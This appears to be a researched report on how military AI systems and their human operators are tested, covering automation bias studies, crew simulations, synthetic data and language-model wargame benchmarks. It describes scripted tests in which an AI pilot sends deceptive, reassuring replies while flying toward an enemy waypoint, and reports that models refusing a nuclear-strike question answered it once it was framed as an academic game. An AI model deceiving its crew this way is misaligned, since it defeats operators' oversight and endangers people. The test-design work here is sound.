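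Evidence from Israel suggests that operators rely too little on AI. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) used a detailed replica of a military AI targeting system. Its abstract, reprinted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, reports that 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias, and that explanations reduced the aversion. This is the largest military sample among these experiments, and the replica makes the results more relevant to targeting than those from a memory game. But reduced aversion is an improvement only if operators do not also become more willing to accept bad advice. A program that adopts the explanations should measure both effects.

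A longer experiment shows why the human comparison group matters. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked with an adviser for three months in a command-and-control simulation. The adviser was a robot for 41 cadets and a person for 21. The cadets then faced a dilemma about sacrificing soldiers or civilians. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 49% of cadets with a robot adviser and 48% of those with a human one changed their answer. When the adviser then recommended the opposite, 28 of the 30 who had changed their answer changed it again.

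Without a human adviser for comparison, the first result might have looked like deference to a machine. But the dilemma has no right answer, so the experiment measured whether advice influenced the cadets' answers, not whether those answers were wrong. It also had no group that was asked again without advice, and because one group had only 21 cadets, it could have missed a modest difference.

Professional experience helps operators catch an AI's mistakes, but perhaps less than commanders would hope. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. Unlike civilians identifying aircraft for the first time, the radiologists were doing their own job. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists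 and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

Tests with civilians at a screen are therefore useful for comparing two displays or finding a confusing symbol, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often a trained crew will miss an error. The experiments disagree on whether soldiers trust AI too much or too little, and none of them can put real lives at stake. Higher stakes might make operators check more carefully, or make them more eager to put some of the blame on a machine.

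### How many errors to plant

Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A test full of planted errors may therefore make operators more watchful than they would be at work, and so overstate how well they catch the AI's mistakes.

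Frequent errors do not always make operators suspicious. Holbrook's participants often followed a robot that was no better than chance, and the radiologists often followed wrong suggestions, which they received in 12 of the last 40 cases. Operators have to notice errors to become suspicious, and Holbrook's participants got no feedback. Testers should therefore match both the error rate and the feedback to real work. For example, if an analyst normally learns a week later whether a vehicle was a truck or a tank, the test should not flag each mistake immediately.

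Realistic error rates create a different problem, which is that testers have very little to count:

| Share of advice that is wrong | Expected errors in 200 trials | Trials needed for 40 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 4,000 |
| 5% | 10 | 800 |
| 20% | 40 | 200 |
| 50% | 100 | 80 |

At 30 seconds a trial, 4,000 trials take 33 hours. Two errors are nearly useless for judging an individual, because an analyst who misses half of all errors still has a one in four chance of catching both.

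One compromise is to split the trials among several analysts. If twenty analysts each spend 100 minutes on 200 trials at a 1% error rate, they will see 40 errors in total. This gives a rough estimate for the group but almost no information about any one analyst, and a unit may not be able to spare twenty trained analysts.

Another option is to give each operator a long run of correct advice and then plant a single error. Testers can treat the response to that error as the main result and use any later errors only to investigate causes, since an operator who has caught one will be looking for more. The radiologists' experiment also opened with ten correct suggestions to make the supposed AI credible. However, with one such error per operator, 60 operators provide only 60 informative trials.

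Testers can also assign operators at random to different error rates. If operators accept 40% of wrong advice when 20% of the advice is wrong, and 60% when 5% is wrong, they would probably accept at least 60% when 1% is wrong. This does not give an exact answer, but it shows which way a test with more frequent errors is biased. It is probably the best choice for a program with limited time, because both groups see enough errors for testers to estimate how often operators accept wrong advice.

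Planted errors can also affect operators after the test. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports experiments in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its mistakes when they later worked alone. Testers who also want to measure how well people perform without the AI should do that first or use different people. After the test, they should tell operators which outputs were false, especially if the operators will soon use the real system.

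### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to warn people that the AI can be wrong. In one experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified images of light and dark cells, and the AI was wrong about one kind of image. In the first phase, people with no AI misclassified 4% of those images. People with the AI's help misclassified 35% if they had received no warning and 32% if they had. In the second phase, the rates with the AI's help were 24% without the warning and 15% with it. The warning did little at first but may have helped later.

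Making operators commit to an answer before they see the AI's does not eliminate overreliance. Holbrook's participants all did this, and most still deferred to the robot when its answer differed from theirs. Committing first may reduce overreliance compared with showing the advice immediately, but Holbrook's experiment did not make that comparison. It also makes the test less like field use if the fielded display will show the AI's mark from the start. In that case, at least one group of operators should see the mark from the start in the test too.

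A first judgement is one example of a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they accept advice. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which such steps reduced overreliance. Results for AI-generated plans are less encouraging. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested two prompts, labelled "Assumptions" and "WhatIf", separately, together and against no prompt. The "WhatIf" group had the highest adjusted accuracy, but the "Assumptions" group did worse than people who had no prompt, apparently because the prompt made them think about the wrong thing.

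That experiment is closer to a staff officer's work with a planning assistant, because a plan can be mostly sound and still contain one fatal mistake. It measured both overreliance and underreliance. Military testers could do the same by planting an impossible fuel figure in some courses of action and leaving others sound.

Language models' fluency may make their advice harder to resist, though *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a plausible concern that the studies it found had not tested directly. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians showed significant automation bias when using a language model. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted incomes and criminal reoffending with an AI's advice, and adding a language model's analysis to explain that advice did not significantly change their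 accuracy, overreliance or underreliance. This held whether the analysis appeared all at once or in sequence.

Uncertainty displays also showed little benefit in Vaccaro and colleagues' pooled results, but one could still help in a particular system if its numbers are accurate and operators have time to use them. Testers can check whether operators reject advice marked 60% certain more often than advice marked 95% certain, and whether the advice they reject is mostly wrong.

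Training has the most encouraging evidence, but that evidence is also the least conclusive. The cadets did better than civilians, but they were not randomly assigned to West Point, so training may not explain the difference. The survey curve also suggests that a short briefing could backfire by teaching operators who know nothing about AI just enough to trust it. Lyell and Coiera's finding is a reason to include AI failures in the training, so that operators do not practise only with a system that is always right. A program can test whether the training helps by giving the course to a random half of its operators and then planting the same errors for everyone.

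The value of any remedy depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose operators have to make their own judgement first, which adds 10 seconds to each of 1,000 marks, or nearly three hours in total. Suppose also that this cuts their acceptance of wrong marks from 60% to 40% but raises their rejection of correct ones from 6% to 8%. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, operators would catch 40 more errors and reject 16 more correct marks. If it is wrong 1% of the time, they would catch two more errors and reject about 20 more correct marks.

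The second trade could still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong mark can lead to a strike, while rejecting a correct one only means another pass by the drone. A program could also require the first judgement only for marks that might lead to a strike. That would save most of the time spent on first judgements, although operators might then assume that every other mark is safe to accept.

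## Simulated missions with whole crews

A drone crew can make every decision correctly and still miss its target. For example, the classifier marks a truck and the analyst rightly accepts the mark, but the message reaches the pilot after the drone has turned for home. Testers look for such failures by putting a whole crew in a simulator, where people sit at the consoles and software simulates the aircraft, the terrain and the enemy. Planting errors in single decisions would not reveal the late message, because the delay happens between decisions.

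Coordination can fail in several ways. An AI pilot may hand back control seconds before the aircraft enters forbidden airspace, too late for a person to work out what is happening. A message may never arrive, or the navigator may be planning from a route the pilot has already abandoned. Crews can also be overloaded when several systems need attention at once, even if each would be easy to manage alone.

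### Choosing the mission and the disruptions

The mission has to make crew members depend on each other, or the test will only measure several people working side by side. A simulator in Arizona does this with a three-person drone crew that photographs ground targets. The navigator tells the pilot about the next target, the pilot and photographer agree on an altitude and speed, and the photographer reports whether the photograph is good (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016, *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*). A mission lasts up to 40 minutes and usually has 11 or 12 targets.

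Testers then script disruptions. Bhatti, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate*, used the disruptions in this table, as well as a combination of equipment and AI failures. The responses are illustrative.

| Disruption | A good response |
|---|---|
| The pilot or photographer loses the display of airspeed, altitude or heading | Ask a crewmate for the figure |
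| Messages stop passing in one direction between photographer and pilot | Send them through the navigator |
| All the workstation screens gradually lose power, then recover | Agree where the mission had got to |
| The AI pilot stops responding properly to messages | Work out that the AI is at fault, not the link |
| The aircraft flies to an enemy waypoint while the AI pilot sends deceptive replies | Check the replies against the aircraft's actual course |

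Disruptions scripted into a simulated mission have to be noticeable. In one experiment, Cooke and colleagues interrupted the text chat between crew members, but the crews mostly failed to notice because delays are normal in chat. As a result, the researchers had to discard their measure of situational awareness. Trying the script on a spare crew first would probably have exposed the problem.

Silent AI faults need particular care because the screen is blank both when the classifier has stopped working and when the road is empty. Testers therefore have to put a vehicle on the road that a working classifier would have marked, and give the crew another way to learn that the vehicle is there, such as a radio report.

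In a later experiment, the aircraft's position triggered the disruptions, so the best crews met more of them than the others did. Testers who use position as a trigger should compare the share of disruptions that crews overcome, because a count would favour crews that got further.

### Measuring how a crew notices and recovers

Suppose a classifier stops producing output 12 minutes into a mission. The analyst first asks about the blank screen at 12:45, and the crew is searching the footage by eye at 15:00. The time to notice is 45 seconds and the time to recover is three minutes. Testers also record the mission result, because even a crew that recovers quickly may have missed the only important convoy.

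Some crews never recover, so the average recovery time can be misleading. If six crews recover in two minutes on average and four are still confused when the mission ends, the two-minute average leaves out those four. The share of crews that recovered within, say, five minutes is a better measure because it includes every crew.

Testers need a timestamped log of messages, speech and control movements to find out why a crew was slow. *Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Cooke, 2019) reproduces a chat excerpt in which an AI pilot requests the next waypoint and the navigator supplies it 56 seconds later. The pilot's next such request goes unanswered for 140 seconds. A tester who looked only at the aircraft's track might blame the pilot for the delay.

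Cooke and colleagues turn such times into a coordination score for each target:

coordination score = (*F* − *I*) ÷ (*F* − *N*)

Here *I* is when the navigator passes on the target information, *N* is when the pilot and photographer negotiate, and *F* is when the photographer reports a good photograph. If these happen at 60, 120 and 180 seconds, the score is 120 ÷ 60 = 2. If the navigator's information arrives at 150 seconds instead, the score is 30 ÷ 60 = 0.5. A score below 1 means that the pilot and photographer began negotiating without the information they needed. A higher score is not always better, because very early information also raises it.

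People usually have to judge the quality of the communication, and they often disagree. Kappa, a measure of agreement between raters, is 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. Two experimenters who rated the same crews' teamwork from 1 to 5 had a kappa of only 0.36, compared with 0.77 when they tagged specific behaviours, such as a repeated request. Testers should therefore prefer counts of defined behaviours to general impressions.

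### A crew with a synthetic pilot

In their main experiment, Cooke and colleagues compared 30 crews, ten with each of three types of pilot: software that the Air Force Research Laboratory had built as a model of human cognition, an inexperienced person, and an experimenter who followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right time. Each crew flew five missions. Crews started with 1,000 points and lost some for missed targets, slow photography and time spent with a warning or alarm active.

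| Average result | Synthetic pilot | Inexperienced person | Experimenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew's score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency in photographing targets | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Status updates within the crew | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |

The synthetic pilot flew worse than the inexperienced human pilots, but its crews' scores did not differ significantly from those of the human pilots' crews. Cooke and colleagues conclude that crews with a synthetic pilot performed as well as all-human crews. That conclusion is too strong, because ten crews in each group are too few to rule out a fairly large difference in either direction. The crews with a synthetic pilot were also significantly less efficient at each target.

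The synthetic pilot scored 889 over 120 runs with simple software partners, above the human average, but 608 when it later joined human crews. Developers who had tested it only with other software would have badly overestimated how well it worked with people.

Crews with the synthetic pilot also saw their scores fall between the first and fifth missions, whereas crews with the experimenter improved. A one-mission test would have missed this. A likely reason is that the synthetic pilot rarely offered information unless asked. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes related findings by McNeese and colleagues that people working with such an AI also became less forthcoming over time.

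In four of the 50 missions (8%), the synthetic pilot stopped interacting with its crew, even when the crew had sent clear and timely messages. The researchers treated the scores from those missions as missing and replaced them with statistical estimates. This makes some sense in a study of coordination, but it would be a mistake in an operational test, because a commander would probably care more about that failure rate than about anything else in the table.

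The software is far older than today's language models, and participants had to write to it in a set format because it handled ordinary chat poorly. A current model could probably handle ordinary chat, but it might still fail to tell the photographer about a change of altitude. Testers would have to rerun the missions to find out.

### A hidden person playing the AI

Testers can begin before the AI software works by using the "Wizard of Oz" technique, in which a hidden person plays the AI while the crew believes it is dealing with a machine. This lets designers try out a display or a form of message while it is still easy to change. It also lets testers stage the same AI failure at the same point for every crew.

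Cooke used the technique with just over 20 drone crews, who flew ten missions in two sessions one or two weeks apart. Crews overcame 65% of display failures, 64% of failures in the AI pilot's comprehension and 41% of malicious attacks. In the attacks, the AI pilot sent reassuring messages while flying into the wrong area. Crews got better at handling display failures over the missions but worse at handling the AI's failures, and their trust in the AI declined.

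The figure for attacks is less reliable than the other two. Each crew faced only one attack, so 41% represents about nine crews, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 23% to 61%. The attack also came in the last ten minutes of the tenth mission, at the end of a seven-hour session. Tired crews with little time left might have done badly against any failure. Testers need to vary the timing of the attack to find out whether deception itself is harder to handle.

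Cooke's team also measured how crews reorganised after a failure. They recorded who was messaging whom each second and calculated the entropy of these patterns over a moving window. Entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where *p* is the share of time spent in each pattern. If only the navigator messages the pilot, the entropy is 0. If the crew divides its time equally among four patterns, it is 2. The researchers then timed how long after each failure the entropy changed most. Crews that overcame display failures tended to take a long time to reach this point in their communications, so quick reorganisation is not always a good sign. Crews that overcame the AI's failures tended to reorganise the controls and the aircraft's movements quickly.

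The main weakness of the technique is that the hidden person may behave unlike the eventual software. A person who understands every misspelt message will make the design look too good. A strict script prevents this but can itself affect the results. In Bhatti and colleagues' study of 30 crews, the hidden pilot ignored misspelt messages and never volunteered information. When failures began, the human crew members trusted each other more and volunteered more information to each other, while both fell between people and the "AI". That may be how people treat an unreliable machine, or how they treat any partner that never volunteers information. The missions with failures always came after the routine one, so the effects of failure are hard to separate from those of time together.

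Testers should also check whether people believed what they were told about their teammates before reading much into the results. In another of Cooke and colleagues' experiments, all 20 crews had an ordinary human pilot, but the researchers told half of them that the pilot was synthetic. Crew scores were almost identical. The crews told they had a synthetic pilot made 696 suggestions, against 511 in the others, though the difference was not statistically significant. At the end, 90% of the people in the "synthetic" group who worked with the pilot said they had suspected a human. The question was leading, so the true share may be lower.

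The hidden person should see only the data that the software would receive, and reply with the delays expected of the software. Where possible, testers should take scripted errors from a prototype's logs, since designers are unlikely to invent errors as awkward as the synthetic pilot's silences. Once the real software exists, testers should repeat the most important missions with it.

### AI advisers in Minecraft

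The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) paid for a much larger set of crew experiments. According to ASU News' *Teaching AI about social intelligence through Minecraft* (2024), its four-year programme, Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST), aimed to make AI better at assisting human teams. In ASIST's third study, teams of three searched a collapsed building in the video game Minecraft. A medic identified injuries, an engineer cleared rubble and a transporter located and moved victims. Each team did two 17-minute missions with one of six AI advisers, a human adviser or no adviser.

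Williams, Bendell and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action*, sorted the AI advisers' messages by content and compared them with scores in the second mission:

| Type of message | Share of all messages | Correlation with mission score |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information, such as a shortcut | 3.2% | 0.32 |
| Mission status, such as time left | 6.5% | 0.25 |
| Encouragement | 30.2% | −0.24 |

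In one mission, a team received the message "Keep going! Do your best teamwork" 38 times in 15 minutes, along with 11 messages praising it for adapting its behaviour. The team received a message about every 18 seconds during a task that required it to talk. A tester who reviewed each message separately might have found nothing wrong.

The correlations do not show that encouragement lowered scores, because advisers may have given struggling teams more encouragement, and the six advisers also differed in other ways. Testers could test whether it did by switching off one adviser's encouragement for a random half of teams.

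It is harder to say whether the advisers helped overall. In *TRIBE*, Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and colleagues (2026) reanalysed transcripts from 111 teams, grouped the missions into eight communication patterns and tracked how teams moved between them. Average scores for the patterns ranged from 421 to 635. Movement in every group with an AI adviser differed significantly from movement in the group without an adviser. The difference for human advisers was not significant.

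Only one of the AI advisers, built at the University of Southern California, made interventions that were followed by clearly more moves up the ranking than down. Of its 80 interventions, 26 (32.5%) came before a move up and 16 (20%) before a move down. This evidence is weak, partly because one of the adviser's developers is also an author of the analysis, and partly because its teams spent many missions in low-ranked patterns, which left them more room to rise.

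Teams without an adviser had the best distribution, with 16 of their 28 missions in the top three patterns and five in the bottom three. Jalal-Kamali and colleagues attribute this to that group having stronger teams. They may be right, but they judged the teams' strength by communication during the missions, which the advisers may already have affected. A practice mission without advisers would have let the testers compare the teams' starting ability and balance the groups.

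If an adviser does not help, testers also need to know whether it misread the team or read it correctly and gave bad advice. *Establishing Human Observer Criterion in Evaluating Artificial Social Intelligence Agents* describes a way to distinguish these failures. The evaluators asked agents to infer participants' training and which type of victim they would rescue next. The evaluators could then check each agent's answers against the facts and compare them with those of other agents and human observers.

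### Several vehicles and how much to disclose

An operator who directs several vehicles has less time to understand each one. *Human–Autonomy Teaming: Definitions, Debates, and Directions* describes the US Air Force's IMPACT system, which lets one operator choose a "play" that expresses the aim of a mission. Software agents then propose how the vehicles should carry it out, and the operator can change any part of the play. Testers can overload such an operator by making two vehicles request decisions at the same moment. They can then record which vehicle has to wait and what happens to it.

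The designers also have to decide how much of the software's reasoning to show the operator. More detail might help the operator spot a bad plan, but reading it leaves less time for the other vehicles. The National Academies observes that much of the research on explaining AI has been about explanations for developers, with much less attention to users under time pressure.

A crew simulator is a good place to settle the question for a particular system. One group could see only the proposed plan, a second could also see the reasons for it, and a third could see the expected result and main uncertainties as well. Testers would plant errors that only the fuller displays make visible, then measure overreliance, underreliance and whether the other vehicles' performance declined. Cooke describes a comparable experiment in Minecraft, in which a hidden person played a "robot" that searched a collapsed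 building and texted a rescuer outside. The researchers varied the type of explanation and measured trust, workload and performance.

### What carries over to real missions

A simulator has physical realism if it looks, sounds and moves like the real equipment. Task realism, which usually matters more for coordination, means giving the crew the same information, dependencies, authority and time pressure as on a real mission. A test using a few desks, a false missile track, launchers on standby and an officer giving ambiguous orders might have revealed the cause of the second Patriot shootdown in 2003. An exact replica of the Patriot control van would not have revealed it if the test had left out battalion headquarters.

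Hughes and Habli use a classification of teams that can help testers check whether a task is realistic. It covers who depends on whom, who leads, how messages flow and whether members could do each other's jobs. These features are hard to judge from how a task looks. Hughes and Habli point out that working with an AI to score goals in a video game involves the same basic types of task as working with one to pilot an aircraft, and that two disaster-response exercises may involve quite different types.

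Physical details still matter when they change the task. Cooke's laboratory moved from voice to text chat partly because the synthetic pilot handled text better. In a comparison of 20 crews, typed messages took an average of 10.5 seconds to reach their reader, whereas speech arrived at once. The voice crews scored higher on every mission, though not significantly. A chat simulation of a crew that works by voice would therefore exaggerate some delays and hide problems such as people talking over each other.

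The crews in the published studies are another limitation. The drone crews were mostly students who had never met. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023) describes ASIST's participants as having minimal expertise in the task. The ASIST advisers could also see every action, what each team member saw, and the results of pre-mission surveys. Few military systems would have this much information about their crew, so the advisers' task may have been unusually easy.

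Validating a simulator requires evidence that its results predict something outside the simulator. Higher scores for experienced crews are a reasonable start, but the simulator could still be wrong about a new display. Running the same crews on matching missions in the simulator and on a range, then comparing how often they miss a fault and how long they take to notice it, is more convincing. If crews take 40 seconds to notice a fault in the simulator and 80 on the range, but display A beats display B in both, the simulator can help choose between the displays but can't be used to set a safe time limit.

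The comparison should use missions that did not shape the simulator. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), a civilian study of an operator searching with six simulated drones, took a similar precaution with its AI by collecting training data in one half of a simulated town and evaluating the advice in the other half. As a further check, testers can recreate the conditions of past accidents without telling the crews what happened, and see whether some crews make the same mistake.

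Even then, the validation applies only to the conditions the testers compared. The National Academies warns that testbeds without real-world uncertainty will miss a critical part of how people and AI perform together. A simulator that correctly predicted how crews handled lost radio links in daylight might be of little use in predicting how they would perform on a night mission with a retrained classifier.

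## Synthetic data and simulated operators

Testers often have no recordings of the conditions they most need to test. An enemy may own only a few launchers of a new type and keep them hidden, and nobody will crash two drones into each other to get footage. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* points out that pictures of pedestrians from many angles are easier to get than pictures of Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles. Booz Allen's *Automating Radar Target Recognition with Simulated Data* says the Pentagon may have few or no radar images of newer enemy weapons. Booz Allen is a contractor that makes simulated radar images, so it has an interest in making this claim, but the claim is plausible.

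Synthetic data comes from a simulation or a model instead of a recording of the world. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) urges the US Air Force to build virtual environments that can produce such data.

### Making the data

To render a scene, testers place a three-dimensional model of a vehicle on modelled terrain, set the sun, weather and camera, and let software calculate the image. Because they placed the vehicle themselves, they know the correct label for the image and exactly how much of the vehicle is hidden, such as 70% behind a wall. But rendered scenes tend to be too clean, lacking the mud on real tanks, the branches tied to their turrets and the noise that real sensors add.

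Testers can also alter real images, for example by adding fog or repainting a truck. This keeps the real background, but the editing may leave traces that affect the classifier. As a control, testers can make a sham edit, in which the software cuts out the truck and puts it back in its original colour. If the classifier's answers change, the test results partly reflect the editing process itself.

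Generative models can produce images, sensor data or text from a written request. A team testing a tool that summarises intercepted messages could ask for 500 messages about a fuel delivery, all in different styles. The model may not produce what the testers requested. If they ask for a particular launcher and get one with the wrong number of axles, they will count a correct rejection as an error. Someone who knows the equipment has to check at least a sample of the output.

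The test images should not come from the generator that supplied the training images. A classifier can learn the quirks of one generator and score well on its images without getting any better at recognising real tanks.

### Covering combinations of conditions

Suppose a test program covers four terrains, three kinds of light, three kinds of weather, three camera angles, three distances and five types of vehicle. That makes 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 = 1,620 combinations, or 81,000 images at 50 per combination. A renderer could produce them, but analysts could not judge them all, and each additional variable multiplies the total. The Department of Defense guidebook says that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in the input can change the output.

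Testers often take a shortcut and cover every pair of values at least once, so that snow appears with dusk, snow with a steep camera angle, and so on. This takes at least 20 combinations, because each of the five vehicles has to appear on each of the four terrains, and a good design needs only a few more. Such a set covers every pair but under 2% of full combinations, so a claim of "full coverage" means little unless the testers say what they covered.

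A test set that covers every pair of conditions can still miss a classifier that fails only on distant trucks in snow at dusk. Testers can reduce this risk by generating more images around each failure they find, changing one condition at a time. They should also include combinations that experienced operators consider dangerous, even if pairwise coverage doesn't require them.

### Finding bias by changing one feature

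A classifier can learn the wrong lesson from its training data. If most of the tan pickup trucks in the training footage carried machine guns, the classifier may treat the colour as a sign of a military vehicle. The average score on recorded footage can hide this:

| Civilian pickups in recorded footage | Number | Wrongly marked as military | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 900 | 27 | 3% |
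| Tan | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| All | 1,000 | 57 | 5.7% |

The system misclassifies 30% of tan civilian pickups, making them potential targets, even though its overall accuracy is 94.3%. Overall accuracy also depends on where the unit goes. To estimate the error rate for a mission, testers multiply each group's error rate by its expected share of the vehicles and add the results. In a region where 60% of civilian pickups are tan and the rest have a 3% error rate, the overall error rate for civilian pickups would be 0.4 × 3% + 0.6 × 30% = 19.2%.

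Testers need enough cases in each group to detect such a difference. If the footage had contained only ten tan pickups and the classifier had got three wrong, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate on them would have run from about 11% to 60%.

The table does not prove that colour causes the errors, because the tan trucks may have been mostly in the desert and the white ones mostly in towns. Testers can check this by rendering 400 scenes twice, changing only the colour of the pickup. Suppose the classifier wrongly marks both versions in 10 scenes, only the tan version in 110 and only the white version in 2. If colour made no difference, the 112 scenes with different answers would split roughly evenly. A split of 110 to 2 leaves little doubt that the classifier is reacting to colour, at least in rendered scenes.

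The same method works for clothing, terrain and dialect. Testers could render a man carrying a shovel in trousers and then in a robe, and count how often the classifier marks the shovel as a rifle in each version. For a message-reading tool, they could write each message in two dialects and have native speakers confirm that the meaning is the same. These edits can easily change more than intended. A loose robe, for example, may also hide part of the shovel, which makes the image harder for anyone to classify. Showing the same pairs to analysts helps testers tell whether the classifier is biased or the picture is difficult.

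### Changing the country or the language

Testers can examine an AI planning assistant in the same way, by changing one detail of a written scenario. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models 76 crisis scenarios and varied which of nine nuclear-armed states the model was advising. The models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States.

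Jensen and colleagues caution that a difference in advice between countries is not proof of bias, and they are right. Repainting a civilian pickup does not make it military, so any change in the answer is an error. Changing the country, however, may change the right answer, because states have different doctrines. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Testers need experts to say how much the advice should differ before they call a difference a bias.

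They also need to repeat each question. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, with the options in random order. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis prompts, and for 24% the model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Someone who asked only once per country could easily mistake this randomness for an effect of the country.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) varies only the language of the prompt. Nine models take over a fictional crisis at round ten, after identical earlier rounds, and make a single decision. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommend a strike far less often when prompted to reason in Japanese than in English. An ally that translates a planning assistant's prompts therefore cannot rely on tests in English. The wording of the task also mattered. Several models refused to say whether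 to launch a nuclear strike when asked directly, but all nine chose when the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game.

Results for one set of models may not hold for another. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier benchmark in which seven models acted most aggressively when playing the United States, the country with the lowest nuclear rate in Jensen and colleagues' results. These findings do not contradict each other because the two benchmarks measured different things, but a program should run its own test on the model version it plans to field. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) offers a possible test design for detecting regional bias, legal risk and moral harm in models that act for states in simulated conflicts.

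### The gap between synthetic and real data

A classifier can become much less accurate when its data changes. In December 2021, Defense One reported a US Air Force general's account of an experimental target recogniser. The Air Force first gave it angled views from a sensor used to search for one surface-to-surface missile, then switched to a different sensor, used to search for several missiles from almost directly overhead. The recogniser was right perhaps 25% of the time but was 90% confident in its answers.

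This was a spoken account with no sample size, and the system is now old. Defense One also does not say that the training data was synthetic. Because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, the result does not show which change hurt performance. Rendering the missiles with one change at a time might have shown this.

The account does illustrate a useful measure, average confidence minus accuracy, which was about 65 percentage points here. Testers should calculate it for each condition, because an analyst who sees "90% certain" beside a wrong mark has a reason to accept the mark.

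Synthetic images differ from real ones in ways that nobody intended, so a good synthetic score may not carry over either. To measure the gap, testers set aside real images that the developers have never used for training the classifier or adjusting the renderer. They then render matching scenes and compare the scores. An invented example shows why they should do this separately for each condition:

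| Condition | Accuracy on synthetic images | Accuracy on real images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 96% | 93% | 3 points |
| Fog | 90% | 66% | 24 points |

Fog lowers the classifier's accuracy by six points on synthetic images but by 27 on real ones, so the rendered fog is evidently too easy. Reporting only the average gap between synthetic and real accuracy would hide this, just as an average accuracy hides a poor subgroup. The estimate of accuracy in real fog is also uncertain. It is based on 100 images, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 75%.

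Testers should set aside whole flights for the test set rather than single frames. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so if one is in the training data and the other in the test set, the classifier's score can overstate how well it handles new images. The set-aside images also become less useful as an independent check each time developers adjust the renderer to close the gap on them.

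Synthetic data can still be useful when there is a gap between synthetic and real results. If a classifier shows the same preference for tan on a small set of real pickups, the bias is probably real even if the renderer exaggerates it. Synthetic images can also help testers choose between two classifiers, if the one that does better on synthetic images usually does better on real ones.

A classifier is difficult to test on a new enemy launcher when testers have no real images of it. They can measure the gap between the classifier's performance on synthetic and real images of an older launcher, or photograph a full-size mock-up of the new one. Either way, they are assuming that results from the substitute will hold for the new launcher. A commander should know that nobody has tested the classifier on the real launcher.

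### Simulated operators

Trained operators are scarce too, and a program cannot call in twenty analysts every time it changes the software. Simulated operators are computer models that stand in for them. DARPA's Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams (EMHAT) program tries to generate data about such teams using simulated people.

The simplest simulated operators follow written rules, like those in Singh and Szajnfarber's road-clearing study. They work well for finding overload before anyone sits at a console. For example, an analyst who takes 25 seconds to judge each mark from a classifier can judge 2.4 a minute. If a new version of the classifier produces three a minute, 36 will be waiting after an hour.

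A rule-based operator cannot reveal behaviour that its programmer did not include. If it is programmed to accept 60% of wrong marks, it will accept about 60% in the simulation, whatever the display looks like. The simulation can show the consequences of automation bias, but not how strong the bias will be.

Language models seem to offer a way round this, because testers can describe the officer and the situation in words and have the model make the decision. So far, most of the relevant evidence comes from wargames, structured exercises in which players make decisions for the sides in a conflict. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, argues for using models as players. It rightly points out that human players differ in background and perform better on some days than others, and that even a well-funded programme could not run enough human games to account for this variation.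 Running thousands of games with a model would give precise results, but if the model imitates officers poorly, those results would describe only the model's behaviour.

### Experts and models in the same crisis

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared human players with simulated ones in a game about a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The human players were 214 national security experts in 48 teams. Separately, three OpenAI models played the same game by simulating discussions within teams of six. The game had 21 possible actions over two moves.

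| | Experts | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions chosen about as often as by experts | n/a | 16 | 10 | 9 |
| Chance of aggression in move two after de-escalation in move one | 65% | 85% | 73% | 86% |

"About as often" means only that the difference was not statistically significant, so some of the matches may conceal real differences that 48 teams were too few to detect. The oldest model had the most matches, which suggests that a more capable model does not necessarily behave more like an officer.

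Lamparth and colleagues also told the models that all the players were strict pacifists, or that all were aggressive sociopaths. This made no significant difference to the actions. A tester who asked these models to play a nervous recruit and then a veteran might therefore have seen the same behaviour from both. The simulated players rarely disagreed with one another, even when instructed to discuss their options.

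The researchers randomly varied what they told teams about a new AI weapon's accuracy and its crew's training. Neither detail had a detectable effect on the experts' choices, but the information about training affected GPT-3.5's. This matters for crew testing because anyone who had used GPT-3.5 in place of the experts would have reported an effect that was not detected in the experts.

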